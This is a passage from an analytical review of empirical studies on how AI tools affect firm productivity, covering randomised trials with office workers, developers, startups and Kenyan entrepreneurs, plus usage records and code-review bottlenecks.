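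The link between AI and commercial performance in the Census survey has another weakness, because the same person usually reports both. An optimistic manager may exaggerate the firm's AI use and its performance. The factory study avoids this problem by taking AI use from the survey and output from official records. Random errors in reported AI use would still push its simpler estimates towards zero, so the average loss could be somewhat larger than 1.33 percent.

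An accurate sales forecast doesn't show how much AI contributed to sales. An insurer's chief executive who can predict next year's sales to within 1 percent would still need to know what sales would have been without AI.

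## Field experiments: giving firms tools, and showing them where to use them

An insurer could find out what its sales would have been without AI by giving AI tools to a random half of its branches and comparing their sales with the other half's. Random assignment should make ambitious managers about equally common in both halves.

Experiments can also separate the effect of AI from the effects of its complements. This is hard to do with company records, because AI skills, clean data and capable managers tend to be found at the same firms. An experimenter can give every firm the same AI and vary only the complements. Most trials, however, have simply given workers a tool and left the organisation unchanged.

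### New tools in unchanged firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI tool built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Data on working time came from the software's logs, so the results don't depend on workers' memory.

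Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email; the average before the trial was 11.7 hours. The 1.3-hour saving is an average that includes people who hardly used the tool. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, for workers who became regular users because they had a licence. Regular users were those who used the tool in at least half the weeks. In effect, Dillon and colleagues divided the 1.3 hours by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, about 36 percent. This assumes that occasional users saved nothing, so 3.6 hours is too high if they saved a little.

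Regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, and they may have finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster. But they spent as long in meetings as before, even though meetings were where workers used Copilot most. Unlike answering email faster, shortening a meeting requires other people's cooperation. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, adds that better meeting tools could reduce time in meetings if people use the summaries to clear their schedules, or increase it if people find meetings more useful and hold more of them.

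The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence. Workers with more licensed colleagues changed their habits in much the same way, so Dillon and colleagues suspect that bigger changes require an effort by the whole institution. The trial couldn't test this, because no firm could buy more than 300 licences.

How much workers used the tool depended partly on their employer. Workers with a licence used it in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. The firm explained 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for a worker's earlier habits and less than 5 percent for the industry. Training or management might be the reason, but Dillon and colleagues neither observed nor randomly assigned them.

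They also measured time, not what workers produced with it. Trials with software developers come closer to measuring output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Randomly chosen developers received an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26 percent. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

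In a smaller trial in early 2025, by contrast, the research group METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on real programming tasks when they could use AI. Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* recounts that METR marked this result out of date in February 2026. METR now estimates that AI reduces task time by 18 percent for the developers who took part again, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal.

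These trials measure what AI adds under the old process. MIT Sloan points out that faster coding under that process can leave finished code waiting for a decision.

### Showing startups where AI fits

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave every firm AI and varied what the firms knew about using it. They studied what they call the *mapping problem*, the difficulty of finding where in its production a firm can gain from AI, and how. People tend to start with the task in front of them, which may not be where the gain is. If a job has ten one-hour steps and AI halves the time for one of them, the job still takes nine and a half hours.

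The trial took place in the AI Founder Sprint, a three-month online training programme for startups run by the business school INSEAD. All 515 startups received about $25,000 in AI credits and tools, plus a three-hour technical class each week. The groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms studied general startup methods, such as defining their ideal customer and testing an idea cheaply, while the 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

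*Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of these case studies. At FazeShift, the invoice-collection startup, the conventional process had eight steps, and clerks copied information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. AI took over the whole sequence, leaving only unusual cases to people. This is a long chain in Demirer and colleagues' sense, with almost all the human handovers removed. Gamma, which makes presentation software, used AI to spot patterns in how customers used its product and to generate new versions, so one product manager could do work that had needed a team. Gamma also had to add the task of having someone test whether each version was an improvement.

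The other two companies changed the order of their work. Ryz Labs fed one product description into several AI coding tools, then tested the results with users in a single session. Ranger first tested other companies' software by hand, learned which steps were routine, automated those, and put off raising money.

A computer randomly assigned startups to the two groups within sets matched on continent, progress so far and number of AI uses. At the start, about half had launched a product and a third had revenue. Both groups had the same AI and the same technical training, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, introduced the results under the heading that startups that adopt AI do better than those that don't. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the full paper, also objects that the control firms had the same AI and training.

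The table shows the main results. The last column comes from the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), in which the researchers listed their planned measures before they had any results.

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms | Status in the registration |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
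| Gained paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 | Secondary |
| Staff sought | No change | Secondary |

Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing, but the treated firms used it more for developing products, planning strategy and running operations. Their extra tasks were internal ones, such as building the product or a financial model. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* gives the example of a field-services startup that turned dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection into one sequence of AI modules.

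Clark also quotes an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by about 26 percent. This is the overall revenue result divided among the extra uses, so it isn't separate evidence. Compounding 26 percent over 2.7 extra uses gives the same overall factor of 1.87. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses, which would be false if a founder found no new uses but picked a better one.

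### Where the extra revenue came from

A few successful startups can earn more than all the others together, so average revenue can nearly double while the typical firm's revenue barely changes. If control firms averaged $10,000 in revenue, the 255 treated firms would need about $2.3 million more in total to average $19,000. Ten firms earning an extra $230,000 each would be enough.

The actual gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so they depend heavily on roughly the top 25 firms in each group. That is a small number, but one lucky startup is unlikely to explain the gains, because a single huge success doesn't move the 90th percentile. The researchers also planned to cap extreme financial figures.

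*The Mapping Problem* mentions a chart in which 46.6 percent of treated firms and 48.1 percent of control firms had revenue. The chart probably shows the end of the programme, since only a third had revenue at the start. If so, the workshops didn't increase the share of firms with revenue, and treated firms' average revenue was higher because those with revenue earned more. The rise in paying customers implies that about 72 percent of treated firms and 61 percent of control firms had them, which is hard to reconcile with the revenue figures. Perhaps some customers had signed up but not yet paid, or founders counted people who were only trying the product.

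A founder deciding whether to attend such workshops can therefore take the 1.9 figure as a sign of a better chance of a big success, but it is a poor forecast for an ordinary startup.

### Founders' own reports

Most of the data came from the founders' weekly reports. Treated founders, who had just spent an hour on uses of AI, may have been quicker to notice and list their own. Two people independently checked each reported use and removed repeats, such as "Claude for coding" one week and "Claude for vibecoding" two weeks later. This prevents double counting, but it can't recover uses that control founders never thought to mention. At least one use on the list, drafting applications to accelerators, has little to do with how a firm makes its product.

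In METR's first trial, developers' impressions of how much AI had helped didn't match the measured times. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who considered this the trial's main lesson. Founders' reports of revenue are less prone to wishful thinking than estimates of time saved, because founders can look revenue up.

The fall in demand for capital is more doubtful. The registration defines demand as the investment founders expected to need, not what they raised or spent. The treated founders had just learned from Ranger's case study that a startup can use AI to grow first and raise money later. Some may have lowered their estimates because the lesson persuaded them, whether or not they could now manage on less.

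The reports also don't show how good the work was. According to *The Mapping Problem*, one startup replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used AI to plan clinical trials. A plan based on a misreading of a drug regulator's rules still counts as a completed task, and the firm may not discover the mistake until long after a ten-week experiment ends.

### Whether other firms would gain as much

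Besides giving the treated firms information, the workshops encouraged founders to rethink their whole business, and the founders could attend optional classes with people who had built companies around AI. Encouragement without the case studies might have produced part of the effect. Testing this would have required a third group that received only the encouragement.

The case studies were also success stories. For every Ranger there may be several companies that automated a service too early and lost their customers, and founders who see only the successes may take risks they don't recognise. Most of the examples concerned software or office work, so a bakery would have less to copy.

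The trial provides some evidence about complements, because it shows what the workshops added at firms that had AI. But Milgrom and Roberts's definition also requires knowing what the workshops would have added at firms without AI. They probably wouldn't have added much, since advice on automating invoices is useless without the means to do it. However, Ranger's approach of doing a job by hand before building a product could help any startup.

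The age of the firms is the biggest reason not to apply the result to an insurer. The median startup had four people, who could change how they worked over a weekend. An insurer that learned where to use AI would still face months of disruption, and in the factory study older plants lost the most after adopting AI. That knowledge may be the main thing a new startup lacks, but an old firm may already have it and still be unable to withstand the disruption.

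Some startups also left before the analysis, as the registration listed 585 enrolled ventures, 70 more than the final sample. The two final groups are almost the same size, which suggests that firms left both at similar rates, though the kinds of firm that left may have differed between groups. Among the firms that remained, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports later attrition of only 1.6 percent.

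### The same advice and different results

A business owner with a list of possible uses still has to pick the good ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp and got three to five practical suggestions in each answer. The control group received a standard business guide. Both groups got regular reminders, so both had a similar reason to tell the researchers that business was going well.

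On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to an index of revenue and profit (0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But the effects went in opposite directions for two groups that the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those above it did about 15 percent better, though the interval for that gain just includes zero. The difference between the groups is more certain, at 0.27 standard deviations with an interval from 0.06 to 0.48.

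In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. They dropped this explanation in the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The gap came from which advice owners chose to follow. The questions they asked and the advice they received don't appear to account for it.

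One participant, who sold milk, asked how to offer more products. Suppose the adviser suggests discounts, home delivery and yoghurt. The discounts could ruin a seller who already earns almost nothing per litre. Another seller remembers that customers keep asking for yoghurt, buys a few pots and sells out. Both have the same list, but the second seller's knowledge of the business makes it valuable.

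Judgement is therefore a plausible complement to AI, but the trial doesn't establish this, because Otis and colleagues sorted owners by past performance and didn't measure judgement. Stronger businesses may have had the cash to follow better but more expensive advice, or enough loyal customers to survive a bad idea. A direct test would give every owner the AI adviser and teach a random half how to evaluate its suggestions.

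The startup trial didn't repeat the Kenyan pattern. Startups that were further ahead at the start generally gained no more than the others, nor did those with technically trained founders. The effect on winning customers was larger among firms that had no customers yet. This may be because the accelerator admitted only founders with decent judgement. It may also matter that somebody had chosen the case studies because the changes in them had worked, while the Kenyan owners had to sort good suggestions from bad ones alone. Well-chosen examples might replace some of the judgement founders lack.

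### Can the knowledge stay scarce?

Knowing where to use AI is like the other intangible assets a firm builds around the technology, but a ten-week trial is too short to show whether this knowledge yields returns for years.

The examples can't stay scarce, because *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, a newsletter article, describes all four companies in enough detail for a reader to copy the approach. Lessons that a founder can learn in a few one-hour sessions won't give a firm much advantage once its competitors have taken the course too, just as a claims route won't if rivals can build it cheaply.

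A firm's own map of where AI is useful is harder to copy. The workshops didn't tell founders which steps to change in their own firms, so the treated firms had to find their additional uses of AI themselves. An insurer might discover after months of trials that AI can settle its windscreen claims safely but fails on hail damage in one region, where garages inflate their bills. A competitor could hear about this and still not know whether AI would handle its own claims the same way. Even founders who already use AI heavily make very different choices about what to hand over to it, according to *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, a summary of research on 199 founders of North American technology startups.

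The map also goes out of date. A step that needed a person in autumn 2025 may not need one now, so a firm that never updates its map will fall behind one that does.

The revenue gain was probably larger because the treated startups were spread across several continents and few of their competitors had attended the workshops. If every firm in a market had learned the same lessons, part of the gain would have gone to customers.

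The researchers planned to check whether each startup was still operating six months after the Sprint, too late for the March 2026 paper. Revenue over a longer period would be more informative. If the control firms catch up within a year, the workshops gave the treated firms a head start on something everyone was about to learn. If the gap lasts, the treated firms built something their rivals couldn't pick up just by watching.

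## Usage records: who adopts AI at work, and where the gains stall

Usage records from AI software can help show which established companies take up AI on their own and what happens to the extra work their staff then produce, which a ten-week trial can't. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links records from ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations, to the financial accounts of US listed companies. It compares 417 companies that had adopted the product with 11,784 that hadn't. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter.

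### What adopters had built beforehand

If organisational capital complements AI, companies that already had a lot of it should have been more likely to adopt AI. To test this, Chatterji and colleagues used the perpetual-inventory method to estimate the stocks each company had built up by 2021 from past spending on overheads and research. For software, they used the amount on the balance sheet. They then checked whether each stock per employee predicted adoption in 2024 and 2025, comparing companies in the same broad industry and controlling for size, revenue, assets and equipment.

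The stocks are measured in log points, a unit for comparing amounts by ratio. One log point more means about 2.7 times as much, so an insurer with an overhead stock of $136,000 per employee is one log point above an insurer with $50,000. The table shows how many percentage points one more log point of each stock added to the chance of adoption.

| Stock per employee in 2021 | All companies | Without technology and research-heavy sectors |
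|---|---|---|
| Overheads | 2.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Research | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Software | 0.8 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Doubling the overhead stock, an increase of about 0.7 log points, was associated with a chance of adoption 1.4 percentage points higher. That is a large difference, since only about 3 percent of the companies in the data were adopters. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers kept only a random sample of the adopters they could identify, to protect OpenAI's commercial information. This lowers every estimated chance of adoption by an unknown factor.

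The stocks date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adoption can't have caused them. The researchers didn't need to guess what share of overheads builds lasting assets, since they only compared companies with one another. But a company with high overheads per employee may simply have more office workers, who have more use for a tool that drafts documents.

Leaving out the technology and research-heavy sectors halves the overhead estimate, but the link may still exist in other sectors. The exclusion removes nearly half the data, and the remaining estimate is compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to 2.4 points. The research estimate holds up better. It looks small partly because the researchers treated companies that report no research spending as having none. A company with a research stock of $10,000 per employee is about nine log points above one with nothing, which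 makes it 3 to 4 points more likely to adopt. Much of the research result may therefore come from the difference between companies that do research and those that don't.

All these results concern one product. A company counted as a non-adopter may use a competitor's AI, or its staff may use ChatGPT through personal accounts. If companies with high overheads also buy more from OpenAI's competitors, the study understates the link between overheads and AI use in general. The estimates are associations, and a well-run company might have both high overheads and an early interest in AI. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. Repeating the analysis would require OpenAI's confidential records.

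### Buying AI and using it heavily

ChatGPT Enterprise generated seven times as many output tokens (small pieces of text) in March 2026 as in June 2025. Output roughly quadrupled among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using the product more.

Companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt. Among companies that had adopted, however, Chatterji and colleagues found no significant link between revenue per employee and any of four measures of use, including messages and tokens per employee. Larger companies used the product less for their size. A company with 2.7 times as many employees generated about half as many tokens per employee. One possible reason is that large retailers and manufacturers employ many people who don't work at a computer.

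The researchers tested the 2021 stocks only against adoption, so the study can't show whether companies with more organisational capital use AI more heavily or earn more from it. It is weaker evidence for complements than a study of output would be, because it shows which things companies have together but not whether the combination produces more.

The records also show that six months after adoption, early-career workers who used the product sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. More than half of users wrote documents or technical text with it in a given week. The heaviest users are junior staff, who can speed up their own tasks but usually can't change what happens to the work afterwards.

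### An example with two steps

Suppose an insurer has nine people handling complicated claims. Six adjusters each write two assessments a day, and three reviewers can each check five. The team settles 12 claims a day, and the reviewers have time to spare.

The insurer then gives the adjusters an AI tool that makes them three times as fast. They now write 36 assessments a day, but the reviewers can still check only 15, so the other 21 join a queue each day. Settled claims rise by 25 percent instead of 200 percent. A tool that made the adjusters ten times as fast would only lengthen the queue.

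To gain more, the insurer can reassign two adjusters as reviewers. The table shows how many claims the team would then settle each day, assuming the two are as good at reviewing as the current reviewers.

| | Six adjusters, three reviewers | Four adjusters, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 8 |
| With AI | 15 | 24 |

Without AI, the new division of work would be a mistake because the team would settle four fewer claims a day, but with AI the team settles nine more than it would under the old division. AI and the new division are complements, as Milgrom and Roberts define them, because AI adds 16 claims a day with the new division and only 3 with the old one.

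The insurer could instead pay the simpler claims without a review. If it skipped the review for 21 of the 36 claims, it could settle all 36 the same day without hiring or reassigning staff. It would also pay for any mistakes the reviewers would have caught, and it might not discover them for months.

### From lines of code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for such queues because developers leave a record at each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected.

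The next table shows the gains for autocomplete and supervised agents 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent writes and edits code across several files while the developer watches.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
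| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% |

A third kind of tool, an agent that works alone on an assigned task, adds another 34 percent to commits. Together the three kinds raise commits by about 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. These totals add up estimates from different groups of developers, so they don't measure any one group's gains.

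Some of the extra lines may be padding, since AI agents tend to write longer code than people do. That can't explain why the gains keep shrinking from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to publish. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

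[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. In the insurer's example σ is zero, because no number of assessments can replace a review. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3.

With autocomplete, A is 3.28 for lines of code. The formula gives a gain of 55 percent for files, close to the 51 percent in the table. Applying it again at each later stage gives 30 percent for commits and 9 percent for releases. The match is close partly because the researchers chose θ and σ to fit these figures. But the formula can also estimate the effect of tools that don't exist yet. If autocomplete could write unlimited code, files would rise by only 59 percent and releases by a little over 9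 percent, so writing code faster could add almost nothing more to releases.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, which is above this limit. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. They expect the gap between writing and publishing to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages. The model also keeps human effort fixed at every stage, whereas a real team could move people from writing to reviewing, as the insurer did.

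The estimates for releases are the least certain. The study had to exclude most developers because they hadn't released anything in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29 percent among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly changed among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. Part of the gain from AI tools could also reflect timing, since developers may adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Adopters of Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits than their comparison group.

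### More apps, but no more users

After software is published, somebody still has to use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and extensions in several online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Google's app store recovered modestly after a long decline.

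Yet each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than earlier groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the new apps aren't very good, or people have no more time to find and try apps than before, and the data don't show which. In either case, a company that already has customers and a way to reach them has an asset that easier coding doesn't provide.

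The stores don't cover software that companies write for themselves. If the insurer's engineers build a better claims system, no one outside the firm will download or rate it, and its value will depend on the claims it helps settle. The GitHub data likewise cover only public projects.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into the product) per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools.

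The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers in the same months. They attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use of AI, though some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, across all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

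The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Well-organised, modern code may be a complement to AI, although the newer projects also used different programming technology. American factories showed a similar pattern, with the largest early losses at older plants.

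Review soon became the bottleneck. The firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also looked less closely, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

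The wait didn't shorten for changes that still got a careful human review. In 2026, the slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours from start to finish, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The firm had let some other changes bypass careful review.

So far this seems to have done little visible harm. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and after AI-written changes, fixes didn't increase more than new features did. But these early signs would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to modify in two years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a merged pull request doesn't prove that a whole product is reliable.

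### Where the two studies disagree

Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrank at each stage, while He and colleagues found that one firm doubled its merged changes. Most of this apparent disagreement about how much review limits output comes from where the studies stopped counting. Both found large gains in pull requests, but He and colleagues did not count releases or sales. The firm also relaxed the limit by changing its review step, which the model of Demirer and colleagues holds fixed.

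They disagree more seriously about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. They looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in early 2025. These developers' gain in commits fell and then levelled off through the next two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out that November. Early adopters of autocomplete, which ran on the same model throughout, showed no such rise.

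He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with practice, measured by the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated. AI users' lead over non-users didn't grow after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

Neither result is decisive. By the last of those releases, the usage logs showed only 36 developers at the firm still working without AI, and some of them had probably used tools that the logs didn't cover. A better model could have helped both groups and left the gap between them unchanged. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause. In the GitHub data, all the early adopters had been practising for months when Opus 4.5 appeared, and that practice may have increased their gains from the better model. OpenAI's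 records give somewhat more support to the explanation based on better models, because use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. But those records measure how much text the product generated, not how much work people finished.

Every competitor gets better models at the same time, and developers take their skills with them when they change jobs. A firm is more likely to keep the gains from a review process that lets safe changes through quickly and sends risky ones to the right people.
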